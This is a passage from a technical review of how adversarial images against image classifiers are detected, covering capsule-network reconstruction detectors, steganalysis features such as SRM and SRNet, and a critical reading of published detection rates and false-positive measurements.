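where u(i) is the output of primary capsule i and W(i, j) is a learned matrix that turns its eight numbers into 16. A capsule that responds to a slanting stroke might, for example, predict a 7 with the same slant, while another matrix turns the same stroke into a prediction about a 4. There are 11,520 votes in all. If a digit really is in the picture, the votes from its various parts should roughly agree about its pose.

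Routing by agreement gives more weight to votes that agree. Each primary capsule divides a total weight of 1 among the ten digits, starting with 0.1 for each. The network then repeats these steps:

1. For each digit j, add up the votes, each multiplied by its weight c(i, j). The result is a vector s(j).
2. Squash s(j) to a length below 1, which gives the digit capsule's output v(j).
3. Take the scalar product of each vote with v(j). It is large when the two vectors point the same way. Add it to a running score b(i, j), which starts at zero.
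4. Compute new weights from the scores: c(i, j) = exp(b(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(b(i, k)).

Suppose one primary capsule's vote for the digit 4 has a scalar product of 2 with that digit's output, and its other nine votes have scalar products of 0 with theirs. The capsule's weight for the 4 rises from 0.1 to e²/(e² + 9), or 0.45, and each of its other weights falls to 0.06. If the agreement stayed the same, another pass would raise the weight for the 4 to 0.86. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes, and by the fifth, the scores of their trained network hardly changed.

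The squashing function in step 2 is

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖).

The first factor sets the new length, and the second keeps the direction of s. A vector of length 5 shrinks to 25/26, or about 0.96, and one of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Long vectors end up with lengths just below 1 and short ones with lengths close to 0, so the length can represent a probability. Training penalises the network when the correct digit's vector is shorter than 0.9 or any other digit's is longer than 0.1.

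Sabour and colleagues hoped that routing would build a tree by assigning each part of a picture to the whole it belongs to. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues found no such tree in capsule networks and argued that the design probably cannot grow beyond toy examples. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) reports that changing the routing method usually leaves the classification unchanged and only makes the weights more extreme. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021), Gu, Wu and Tresp report that routing takes more computation than any other part of the network, and they suspect that it obscures the gradients attackers need.

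None of this rules out the detector, which depends on a different part of the network.

### Redrawing the image

Sabour and colleagues attached a second network, a decoder, that redraws the input from the digit capsules. It has layers of 512 and 1,024 units and one output for each of the 784 pixels. The ten capsules produce 160 numbers, and a mask sets all but the 16 that belong to one digit to zero before the decoder receives them. The position of these 16 numbers determines which digit the decoder draws, and their values determine how the digit looks. One of the 16 almost always controls the digit's width.

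During training, the mask keeps the capsule of the correct digit, and the decoder learns to minimise the L2 distance between its reconstruction and the input. Sabour and colleagues minimise the squared distance, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not outweigh the classification loss. The reconstruction error also trains the capsules, so they have to retain enough information about the image to reconstruct it.

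The decoder was meant to improve classification, and with three routing passes it reduced the error rate on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%. Without the decoder, three passes did no better than one. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) later removed or replaced the components of the design one by one and found that routing and the learned vote matrices could make the network less robust to rotated, stretched and overlapping digits, while some of its other components helped. They did not test adversarial perturbations in that comparison, but their results are a reason not to attribute all of a capsule network's strengths to routing.

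### The rejection rule

When the network is in use, nobody has told it the correct digit, so the mask keeps the capsule with the longest vector, called the winning capsule. If r is the decoder and v(f(x)) the winning capsule's output for the image x, the suspicion score is

d(x) = ‖r(v(f(x))) − x‖₂.

The detector rejects an image x if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold θ. Frosst and colleagues set θ at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation images, and Qin and colleagues kept that rule when they extended the work in 2019.

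The network and its decoder train on ordinary labelled images, and the threshold also comes from ordinary images, so no step uses an adversarial image. Unlike the steganalysis detectors of Liu and colleagues, a capsule detector does not need separate training for each attack, but it also learns nothing about what attacks look like. It rejects any image it reconstructs badly, including an unaltered digit in unusual handwriting.

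The score also matches human perception poorly because it uses the L2 distance. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels high and one pixel wide moves one pixel sideways, the digit looks the same, but 40 pixels change between black and white, giving a distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is more than twice the distance produced by changing every pixel by 0.1. Qin and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in complex colour photographs, where two pictures of the same thing can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

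### Why the predicted class should give an attack away

Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image of a 4 as a 3, though it still looks like a 4 to a person. The decoder receives the capsule for 3, and if it produces a 3, the reconstruction won't match the input. Frosst and colleagues show a 6 and a 9 that the network classified as 1s after an FGSM attack, and the reconstructions look more like 1s than the inputs do.

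Some researchers argue that adversarial images can lie among natural images rather than outside them. A detector that checks only whether an image looks natural, ignoring the label the classifier gave it, could therefore miss them. For example, it could accept a natural-looking 4 that the classifier had labelled a 3.

For ordinary MNIST images, Qin and colleagues found that the distance was much smaller when the decoder used the correct capsule than when it used any other. Some of this gap arises because the decoder was trained only on the correct capsule, and not to produce sensible images from the other nine.

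However, the decoder may not draw a typical 3 when it receives the capsule for 3. An attack changes the 16 pose parameters as well as the label, so the drawing may be blurred or even resemble the original 4. When Frosst and colleagues redrew FGSM images from each capsule in turn, none of the drawings looked sensible, including those from the predicted and correct classes.

The perturbation also adds to the distance directly. Sixteen numbers cannot describe an arbitrary pattern of noise over 784 pixels, so the decoder leaves most of it out. At the common MNIST bound of 0.3 per pixel, the noise can have an L2 size of up to 8.4. A detector may therefore reject a heavily altered image even if the label is still right, as Frosst and colleagues observed. Against attacks that make much smaller changes, such as Carlini-Wagner, the detector relies more on the mismatch between picture and class.

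### The same test without capsules

The rejection rule doesn't require capsules. Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, built two ordinary convolutional networks for comparison. In both, the last hidden layer has one group of units per class, and the sum of each group is the score for its class. CNN+CR (conditional reconstruction), which *DARCCC* calls "Masked CNN+R", masks every group except that of the predicted class, while CNN+R has no mask.

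| Network | Score for a class | What the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | length of the class's capsule | the predicted class's capsule, with zeros for the rest |
| CNN+CR | sum of the class's group of units | the predicted class's group, with zeros for the rest |
| CNN+R | sum of the class's group of units | all the groups |

CapsNet, CNN+CR and CNN+R have the same number of parameters and the same kind of decoder, and their error rates on ordinary MNIST images were 0.6% to 0.7%. Comparing CapsNet with CNN+CR tests whether capsules help. Comparing CNN+CR with CNN+R is meant to test whether the predicted class helps, but the mask also reduces how much information the decoder receives. With ten groups of equal size, the decoder in CNN+R receives ten times as many numbers about the image as in CNN+CR, so it can redraw more of the input, perhaps including some of the perturbation.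 A better result for CNN+CR could therefore come from the class information, the tighter limit on the decoder's input, or both.

### Background capsules and a second reading

MNIST digits sit on a plain black background, but in a photograph one class capsule would have to describe both the object and everything around it. Sabour and colleagues had already found that their capsule network did better when it could account for the whole image, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were too varied for it to do so. Qin and colleagues conceded in 2019 that reconstructing an entire ImageNet photograph from the encoding of one object "seems misguided".

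Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, responded by adding background capsules, which belong to no class. The mask never removes them, so the decoder always receives them all along with the winning class capsule. Of the 25 capsules in the final layer, ten represent the classes in CIFAR-10 or in SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and the other 15 are background capsules.

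The background capsules may weaken the link between the reconstruction and the winning class. In the SVHN network, each capsule outputs four numbers, so the decoder receives 60 numbers from the background capsules and only four from the winning one. The training losses do not prevent the background capsules from also encoding the digit. If these capsules do encode it, the decoder could reconstruct the input closely whichever class wins.

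This network also uses only one routing pass. If the scores start at zero, as in the original design, the network counts every vote equally and never uses the updated weights, so it is a capsule network without routing by agreement.

The 2020 design adds a further training loss, the cycle-consistency loss. The network redraws the image from the winning capsule, classifies the drawing, and incurs a penalty if the drawing's class differs from that of the input:

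cycle loss = L(r(v(f(x))), f(x)),

where L is the classification loss. The aim is for a drawing made from the capsule for 3 to look like a 3 to the network.

Three detectors then examine each image:

- The global threshold detector is the original rule. It rejects the image if the winning capsule's drawing is further than θ from the input.
- The local best detector redraws the image from every class capsule and rejects it if some other capsule's drawing is closer to the input than the winner's.
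- The cycle-consistency detector classifies the winning capsule's drawing and rejects the image if this second label differs from the first.

The system rejects an image if any of its three detectors does, which makes evasion harder but also increases false alarms. Only the global detector has a threshold, θ, so raising it can't remove false alarms from the other two. The cycle-consistency detector in particular depends on training the network with the cycle loss. Without that loss, it wrongly rejected 33.46% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

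### A 4 that the network reads as a 3

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* follows one image of a 4 that a PGD attack has caused the network to classify as a 3. The labels in the table below come from the paper, but the distances and the threshold are invented for illustration.

| | Original image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label | 4 | 3 |
| Distance to the drawing from capsule 4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
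| Distance to the drawing from capsule 3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Smallest distance for the other eight capsules | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Network's label for the winning capsule's drawing | 4 | 4 |
| Global threshold detector, θ = 3.5 | accepts | accepts |
| Local best detector | accepts | rejects |
| Cycle-consistency detector | accepts | rejects |

For the original image, the network selects capsule 4. That capsule's reconstruction is at a distance of 2.1 from the input, which is below the threshold and closer than any other capsule's reconstruction. The network also classifies the reconstruction as a 4, so all three detectors accept the image.

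After the attack, capsule 3 is the winning capsule. Its reconstruction is 3.2 from the input, further than before but still within the threshold, so the global detector alone would accept the image. The local best detector rejects it because capsule 4's reconstruction is closer, at 2.8. The cycle-consistency detector rejects it because the network classifies the image as a 3 but the reconstruction from capsule 3 as a 4.

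If the decoder had drawn a convincing 3, the network would have classified the drawing as a 3 and the cycle-consistency detector would have accepted the image. But a convincing 3 would probably be very different from a picture of a 4, so the global detector could then reject the image. To evade all three detectors, an attacker needs an image for which capsule 3's drawing is close to the image, closer than any other capsule's drawing, and classified by the network as a 3. One way to achieve this is to make the image itself look like a 3, which the paper calls deflection.

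### Redrawing without a label, and drawing before labelling

Detectors based on reconstruction are older than capsule networks. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress or otherwise transform an image and then try to reproduce it. They are trained only on ordinary images, so MagNet, like the later capsule detectors, needs no attack examples for training. It rejects an image if the autoencoder reproduces it badly, using a threshold set from the false positive rate on validation images. However, the autoencoder has no information about the label, so the reconstruction error can be small even when the classifier has called a 4 a 3.

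Some of MagNet's autoencoders can hardly represent a class. The one for CIFAR-10 has three layers of three-by-three filters and never reduces the resolution, so each output pixel depends only on a seven-by-seven patch of the input. It therefore tests whether small patches look normal, which is closer to predicting a pixel from its neighbours than to redrawing a whole object.

Meng and Chen also noticed that an attacked image could have a small reconstruction error and still receive very different class probabilities after the autoencoder reconstructed it. Their second kind of detector rejects an image when the probabilities before and after reconstruction differ too much. The cycle-consistency detector is similar, but it compares only the top labels, and its reconstruction depends on the class the network has just predicted.

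In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced analysis by synthesis, which reconstructs an image before labelling it, reversing the order used by capsule-reconstruction detectors. The method has a separate generative model for each digit. It searches each model for the settings that best reproduce the image, while penalising settings that are unusual for that digit, then chooses the digit with the best overall fit. The local best detector makes much the same comparison between classes, but only to check a label the network has already chosen.

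The search is slow because, for each digit, the method tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The original capsule detector makes only one reconstruction. Schott and colleagues accepted the slower search because a network that computed the settings directly from the image would be open to attack. Capsule detectors have this weakness, since the network under attack supplies both the label and the pose parameters for the reconstruction.

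Analysis by synthesis, the slower method, also allows a mathematical guarantee. A small change to the image can change each model's fit only by a limited amount, so Schott and colleagues could calculate a minimum size for any successful L2 perturbation. This minimum averaged 0.69 on MNIST, assuming that the search finds the best possible fit. None of the capsule papers derives such a bound. On CIFAR-10, though, analysis by synthesis labelled only 54% of test images correctly in a preliminary experiment, compared with 92.6% for the 2020 capsule network.

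Later detectors also use reconstruction, but without capsules. The detector in *MixDefense* (2021) compresses the image to a vector, then gives the vector and a class label to an image generator to redraw the image. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) doesn't redraw the image. It uses small networks to reconstruct the activity of a classifier's inner layers from its final layer, and measures the error in that reconstruction, which avoids comparing images pixel by pixel.

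## Tests with attacks that ignore the detector

The detectors' designers first tested them with standard attacks, which target only the classifier. The results varied widely. On MNIST, some detectors caught every successful attack, but on photographs of house numbers, 94% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled a capsule network and got past its detector.

### A pixel filter on MNIST

Schöttle and colleagues tested their filter on the 10,000 MNIST test images. They downloaded two classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had published, one ordinary and one trained on PGD images with ε = 0.3 to resist attack. They attacked every test image on both classifiers with PGD, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01. This produced a million attacked images (the paper's figure of 100,000 is a mistake). The table gives the share that the detector rejected.

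| ε | Attacks on the ordinary classifier | Attacks on the adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The detector rejected none of the 10,000 ordinary test images, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. The threshold depends on one image, the highest-scoring of the 50,000 training digits. A larger training set could have raised the threshold, and with it the number of missed attacks, but could not have lowered either.

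The paper's text and table give conflicting results for the adversarially trained classifier. According to the text, the detector separates attacked from ordinary images perfectly when ε is 0.31 or higher, but the table gives a true positive rate of only 13.7% at ε = 0.33.

Schöttle and colleagues then combined the two defences, so that the classifier labelled only the images that the detector accepted. They counted a rejected attack as a correct outcome, so an attack succeeded only if it passed the detector and got a wrong label. The combination's accuracy never fell below 50% with the ordinary classifier or 96% with the adversarially trained one, so the undetected rate never exceeded 50% and 4% respectively.

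At ε = 0.30, the classifier accounts for most of the 96%. The detector rejected 4.7% of the attacked images, so the classifier must have labelled at least 91.3% of the attacked images correctly. The 96% is hard to reconcile with the table for stronger attacks. At ε = 0.35, the detector rejected 32 of every 100 images, so the classifier would have had to label at least 64 of the other 68 correctly, although its training covered changes of only 0.3. If the claim of perfect separation is wrong, the 96% figure may also be wrong.

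### Rich features on ImageNet photographs

Liu and colleagues used much larger images and much weaker attacks. Their strongest attack had ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, which is about 0.03 on the scale that Schöttle and colleagues used. The simple filter detected no attacks even at 0.05.

They chose 40,000 ImageNet photographs at random and attacked VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, with four untargeted attacks. For the iterative attack (IGSM) they changed each pixel by 1 per step, and for Carlini-Wagner they set κ = 0, which stops as soon as the label changes. They trained the detectors on 25,000 photographs, validated them on 5,000 and tested them on 10,000, pairing each photograph with an attacked copy.

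Each score in the table below is the average of the share of ordinary images that the detector accepted and the share of attacked images that it rejected. Random guessing would score 50%. "Enhanced" means the detector used the map of pixels an attack is likely to change. The last column gives the scores of RBF-SVM, an older detector that looks for unusual activity in the classifier's later layers.

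| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM | RBF-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.6% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 83.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| IGSM, ε = 2 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| IGSM, ε = 8 | 96.0% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.5% |
| DeepFool | 85.2% | 87.5% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 59.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.7% | 81.6% | 89.5% | 92.9% | 52.6% |

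All five detectors did worst on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Plain SPAM missed about a third of the Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly rejected 30% of the ordinary ones. Enhanced SRM caught 93.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly rejected 7.7% of the ordinary ones. The map let SPAM nearly match SRM on FGSM and IGSM with 686 features instead of 34,671, but SRM remained well ahead on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

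These results are strong for invisible perturbations, but the conditions favoured the detectors. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, apparently at the same strength, which a real defender would not know in advance. SPAM accepted 94.9% of ordinary images in the FGSM test with ε = 2 and 97.1% in the test with ε = 8. Ordinary images have no ε, so a single detector with a fixed threshold would have accepted the same share in both tests.

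Liu and colleagues also counted all 40,000 altered copies as adversarial, so a detector got credit for rejecting copies that had failed to fool VGG-16.

Schöttle and colleagues' success on MNIST is consistent with Liu and colleagues' warning about small images. The simple filter Schöttle and colleagues used computes one average instead of hundreds of frequencies, and the changes it had to detect were several times as large.

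### Capsule reconstruction on digits, clothes and house numbers

Frosst and colleagues tested their capsule network and two convolutional networks with decoders, CNN+CR and CNN+R, on MNIST, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of ten kinds of clothing. In a black-box test, they made FGSM images by attacking a separate convolutional network that had no decoder. In a white-box test, they ran BIM against each network, targeting every class in turn and increasing the perturbation by 0.01 per step.

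They reported the detection rates only in plots and described the results in general terms. All three networks detected the black-box attacks accurately. All three also detected BIM attacks "to some degree" on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the capsule network detected them on SVHN.

Qin and colleagues reported the missing numbers in 2019. They set ε to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets, and ran PGD for 200 to 1,000 steps so that it would converge. The detectors' thresholds allowed 5% false positives on validation images. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the undetected rate, in per cent.

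| Images | Network | PGD, targeted | PGD, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CapsNet | 86 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 2 | 100 / 19 |
| MNIST | CNN+CR | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 28 |
| MNIST | CNN+R | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CapsNet | 55 / 10 | 87 / 51 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+CR | 89 / 28 | 100 / 24 | 87 / 37 | 100 / 72 |
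| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+R | 98 / 19 | 100 / 34 | 99 / 81 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN | CapsNet | 84 / 46 | 99 / 68 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 94 |
| SVHN | CNN+CR | 99 / 90 | 100 / 89 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 90 |
| SVHN | CNN+R | 100 / 86 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 95 |

The table omits BIM because its undetected rates never differed from PGD's by more than two percentage points. It omits FGSM because that attack often failed to fool the capsule network. Qin and colleagues list an FGSM step size of 0.05, so if the attack took a single step, it used only a sixth of the change allowed on MNIST.

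On MNIST, no successful PGD image escaped any of the three detectors. Part of the reason is that PGD can add a lot of noise, which the decoder cannot redraw. With ε = 0.3, the noise can reach an L2 size of 8.4, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of only about 2 to fool an ordinary MNIST network. The capsule detector did worse against the fainter Carlini-Wagner changes, and 19% of the untargeted images fooled the network undetected.

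Qin and colleagues write that capsule models almost always had the lowest undetected rates. One exception is untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where the capsule network had the highest rate of the three. The capsule network's advantage sometimes came from its classifier rather than its detector. For targeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, its undetected rate was 10% and CNN+R's was 19%, but only 55% of the attacks had fooled the capsule network, compared with 98% for CNN+R. Among the attacks that succeeded, nearly the same share escaped detection on the capsule network (18%) as on CNN+R (19%).

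On SVHN, the capsule detector helped against targeted PGD, missing 55% of the successful attacks while the other two detectors missed 86% and 91%. All three were nearly useless against Carlini-Wagner, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the detector's reliance on the L2 distance.

For their black-box test on MNIST, they trained a second network of each type, attacked it with PGD, and passed the resulting images to the original network. The undetected rate was 0% for all three types. The paper's text reports higher undetected rates for the two convolutional networks, but its table does not support this for PGD. The test was easy for the capsule detector because only 1.5% of the targeted attacks and 8.5% of the untargeted ones fooled the capsule network at all.

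### Three detectors on colour images

The 2020 network, with its background capsules and three detectors, was an attempt to do better on colour images. Qin and colleagues tested it with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the pixel changes rather than the largest one. All the attacks were targeted. For PGD, ε was 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These are the success rates before any detection:

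| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 100.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.6% | 1.7% | 78.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 96.0% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 15.5% |

The undetected rate for white-box PGD on SVHN was below 10%, at a small false positive rate. This is much lower than the 2019 capsule network's 46%, although the 2019 test allowed PGD a larger change (0.1, or about 25/255). Qin and colleagues did not repeat the untargeted attacks, which had been harder to detect in 2019.

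On CIFAR-10 the undetected rate was about 22% for PGD and, at a false positive rate of 5%, 4.6% for Carlini-Wagner. PGD's success rate was 49.3%, so about 45% of the PGD images that fooled the network also passed all three detectors. For Carlini-Wagner the share was about 6%.

PGD had replaced Carlini-Wagner as the harder attack to detect. Qin and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the cycle-consistency detector is a plausible cause. Carlini-Wagner normally moves an image only just into the target class, so a slightly imperfect reconstruction may fall back into the original class, and the detector would flag the change of label. PGD keeps pushing the image further into the target class until it runs out of steps.

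Qin and colleagues also take the black-box results as evidence that detection works, since the highest undetected rate on CIFAR-10 was around 13%. But no black-box attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 15.5% of the time, so the detectors missed more than four-fifths of the successful images from the attack that reached 13%. The undetected rate was low mainly because images made for another network rarely fooled this one, and the detectors added little.

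### The black background of MNIST

Detectors have an advantage on MNIST that they lack on photographs. Carlini and Wagner discovered this while examining a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images they explain. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to ordinary ones, which looked like a general property of adversarial images.

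The cause was the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred smaller pictures of digits on a 28-by-28 grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always black. The last 74 patterns consist mainly of these edge pixels and account for almost none of the variation between ordinary digits. A typical attack slightly brightens some of the edge pixels. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

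A detector could catch such attacks on MNIST just by rejecting every digit with a grey pixel at the edge. Schöttle and colleagues' filter is more general, but it also gives most weight to the flat black background. A capsule detector may also benefit from this background, because its decoder has learned to draw it and any noise there adds directly to the reconstruction error. The capsule detector performs far worse on SVHN than on MNIST, which fits this explanation. But SVHN also differs in its colours, its clutter and the neighbouring digits in many of its pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the background.

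This objection does not apply to Liu and colleagues' results, because ImageNet photographs have no standard background. Their 93% score against Carlini-Wagner is therefore better evidence of a real trace than a perfect score on MNIST.

### Half of all images attacked

Liu and colleagues' tests have a different weakness, because they used equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images and left the ensemble's assumption of an equal split unchanged. Enhanced SRM's 92.9% against Carlini-Wagner is excellent for that split. If only 100 in a million images were such attacks, however, the detector would catch about 93 of them and wrongly reject about 76,700 ordinary images, or roughly 820 for every attack caught. Even at the error rates from its best test, against FGSM with ε = 8, it would reject about 70 ordinary images per attack.

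Steinebach, Liu and Ester (2019), in *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*, write that people share up to 100 million new pictures a day on social networks. A detector with the 5% false positive rate that Qin and colleagues allowed would reject up to five million ordinary pictures a day.

Schöttle and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting no false positives in training, but their detector missed weak attacks as a result. Their 10,000 ordinary test images are still too few to show that the false-positive rate is low enough for a service where attacks are rare. Steganalysts know this difficulty from their own field. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper, states that most published results, including its authors' own, apply "in laboratory conditions".

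*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, and the share of attacks caught. It warns that precision is misleading if the test contains too many attacks. This applies to *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which reports precision on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images at a target false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of attacks would have a precision of 98% in such a test, but only about 0.4% if one image in 10,000 were an attack.

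Small test sets also make low false positive rates hard to measure. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that examines how a network processes an image, and tests it on CIFAR-10 with 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial examples per attack. Each false alarm adds half a percentage point to the measured false positive rate, so the test is too small to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

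An equal split is still useful for comparing two detectors, and it does no harm to the undetected rate, which counts only attacked images.

### Traces an attacker need not leave

These objections don't change the main finding that FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all leave traces that some detector can measure. On ImageNet, the traces are clear even when the perturbation is very small.

However, the attacks were not designed to avoid leaving these traces. FGSM's formula does not penalise unnatural pixel patterns, and Carlini-Wagner penalises the size of the perturbation but not its effect on neighbouring pixels. A detector's success against these attacks therefore does not show whether other perturbations could fool the classifier without leaving the traces.

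Schöttle and colleagues' results suggest that some attacks can evade their detector without being designed to. At ε = 0.30, it caught every attack on the ordinary classifier but only 4.7% of those on the adversarially trained one, although both tests used the same attack method, bound and original digits. Against the adversarially trained classifier, PGD made more uniform changes, which the filter tends to miss. Many of those images did not fool the classifier, so they do not prove that evasion is possible, but they show that the trace an attack leaves depends on the classifier as well as on the size of the perturbation.

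Two other detectors that Qin and colleagues included for comparison in 2020 provide more direct evidence. Both did better than the capsule system against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with undetected rates of 0.1% and 0.0%, so anyone choosing a detector by that score would have picked one of them. Their undetected rates were 97.8% and 98.4% against PGD attacks designed to evade them.

Testing a detector with more of the standard attacks does not necessarily help, because many of them work in similar ways. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which sets its threshold to reject 5% of clean images, reports similar detection rates for PGD and two other L∞ attacks on all three of its image collections, but a different pattern for an L2 attack modelled on Carlini-Wagner. It therefore also tests each detector with an attack optimised against that detector's own score. In *Detecting Adversarial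 Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) begin with a separate detector for each attack, much as Liu and colleagues did. They then test their detectors with attacks absent from training and with attacks that take the detector into account.

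## Tests with unfamiliar attacks, altered images and newer models

Liu and colleagues tested each detector on the same attack it was trained on. In practice, the attack may be unfamiliar, and the images may come from an unfamiliar camera or a website that has compressed them. Several later tests change these conditions, but in most of them the attacker still doesn't try to evade the detector.

### Training on FGSM, testing on other attacks

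Bonnet and colleagues repeated the steganalysis test on ImageNet photographs, replacing VGG-16 with a newer and more accurate classifier, EfficientNet-b0. They trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and attacked photographs, using only FGSM for the attacks, and set aside 1,000 other photographs for testing. One detector used SRM's 34,671 features, computed from brightness alone, another used SCRMQ1, a colour version of SRM with 18,157 features, and the third was SRNet.

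The team tested the detectors against FGSM, an L2 version of PGD, Carlini-Wagner, and DDN, an L2 attack that directly produces whole-number pixels. For FGSM and PGD, the team raised the strength only until the label changed. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The L2 sizes are averages on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 size | SRM | SCRMQ1 | SRNet |
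|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD (L2) | 88.0% | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.7% | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The unfamiliar attacks cost the detectors little. SRNet caught PGD and Carlini-Wagner images about as often as FGSM images, although their perturbations were only a third as large. Against PGD, the chance of fooling both EfficientNet and SRNet was 88.0% × 6.7%, or 5.9%. (The same paper also tests attacks designed to avoid detection, which did far better.)

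Changing the classifier had a larger effect. Bonnet and colleagues also attacked a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images. PGD needed larger perturbations to fool this version, with an average L2 size of 112, yet SRNet's detection rate fell to 87.5%. PGD fooled the classifier less often, 71.8% of the time, but its chance of fooling both classifier and detector rose to 9.0%. The detectors had trained only on attacks against the ordinary EfficientNet, so unfamiliar perturbations may explain some of the drop in detection.

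Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' high SRM scores, and suggested that finer attacks or pixel rounding might explain the difference. Bonnet and colleagues' attacks were certainly finer. An L2 size of 286, spread over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, is a root-mean-square change of only 0.74, whereas Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack changed nearly every pixel by 2.

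The two papers also use different measures, which exaggerates the gap. SRM detected 68.8% of Carlini-Wagner images and accepted 95% of ordinary ones, an average of 81.9%, compared with 89.5% for Liu and colleagues. On FGSM the same calculation gives 83.5%, compared with at least 97.7%, so most of the disagreement is about FGSM, the attack whose strength differed most between the papers.

### Why rounding matters

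Saving an attacked image as an ordinary file rounds its pixel values, which can undo a weak attack. If an attack spread an L2 change of 84 evenly over a photograph, each colour value would change by 0.22, and rounding to the nearest whole number would restore the original. A perturbation of this size must therefore be concentrated in fewer values to remain after rounding. Since each whole-number change is at least 1, an L2 change of 84 can alter at most 84² = 7,056 values, less than 5% of the total.

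Bonnet and colleagues therefore rounded the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images with a method that chooses a nearby whole number for each value so that the label stays wrong and the L2 distance stays small. For example, ordinary rounding turns 100.3 into 100, but this method may choose 101 if the classifier is sensitive to that pixel.

A test that skips rounding can be misleading. If the attacked images keep fractional pixel values while the ordinary images have whole-number ones, a detector can tell them apart by the fractions alone. Those fractions disappear when the attacker saves the file.

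### SRM filters inside a neural network

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, kept SRM's filters but replaced its counting step with a neural network. One stream of their detector takes the colour image, and the other takes the residuals from three fixed SRM filters. The detector combines features from both streams to classify the image as adversarial or not.

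The team started with total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. On ImageNet it averaged 13,390 for ordinary photographs and between 14,465 and 17,307 for attacked ones, depending on the attack. An increase of 8% to 29% would not identify an attack on its own, since a photograph of gravel has a far higher total variation than one of the sky. The residuals give the network more detail about where and how neighbouring pixels differ.

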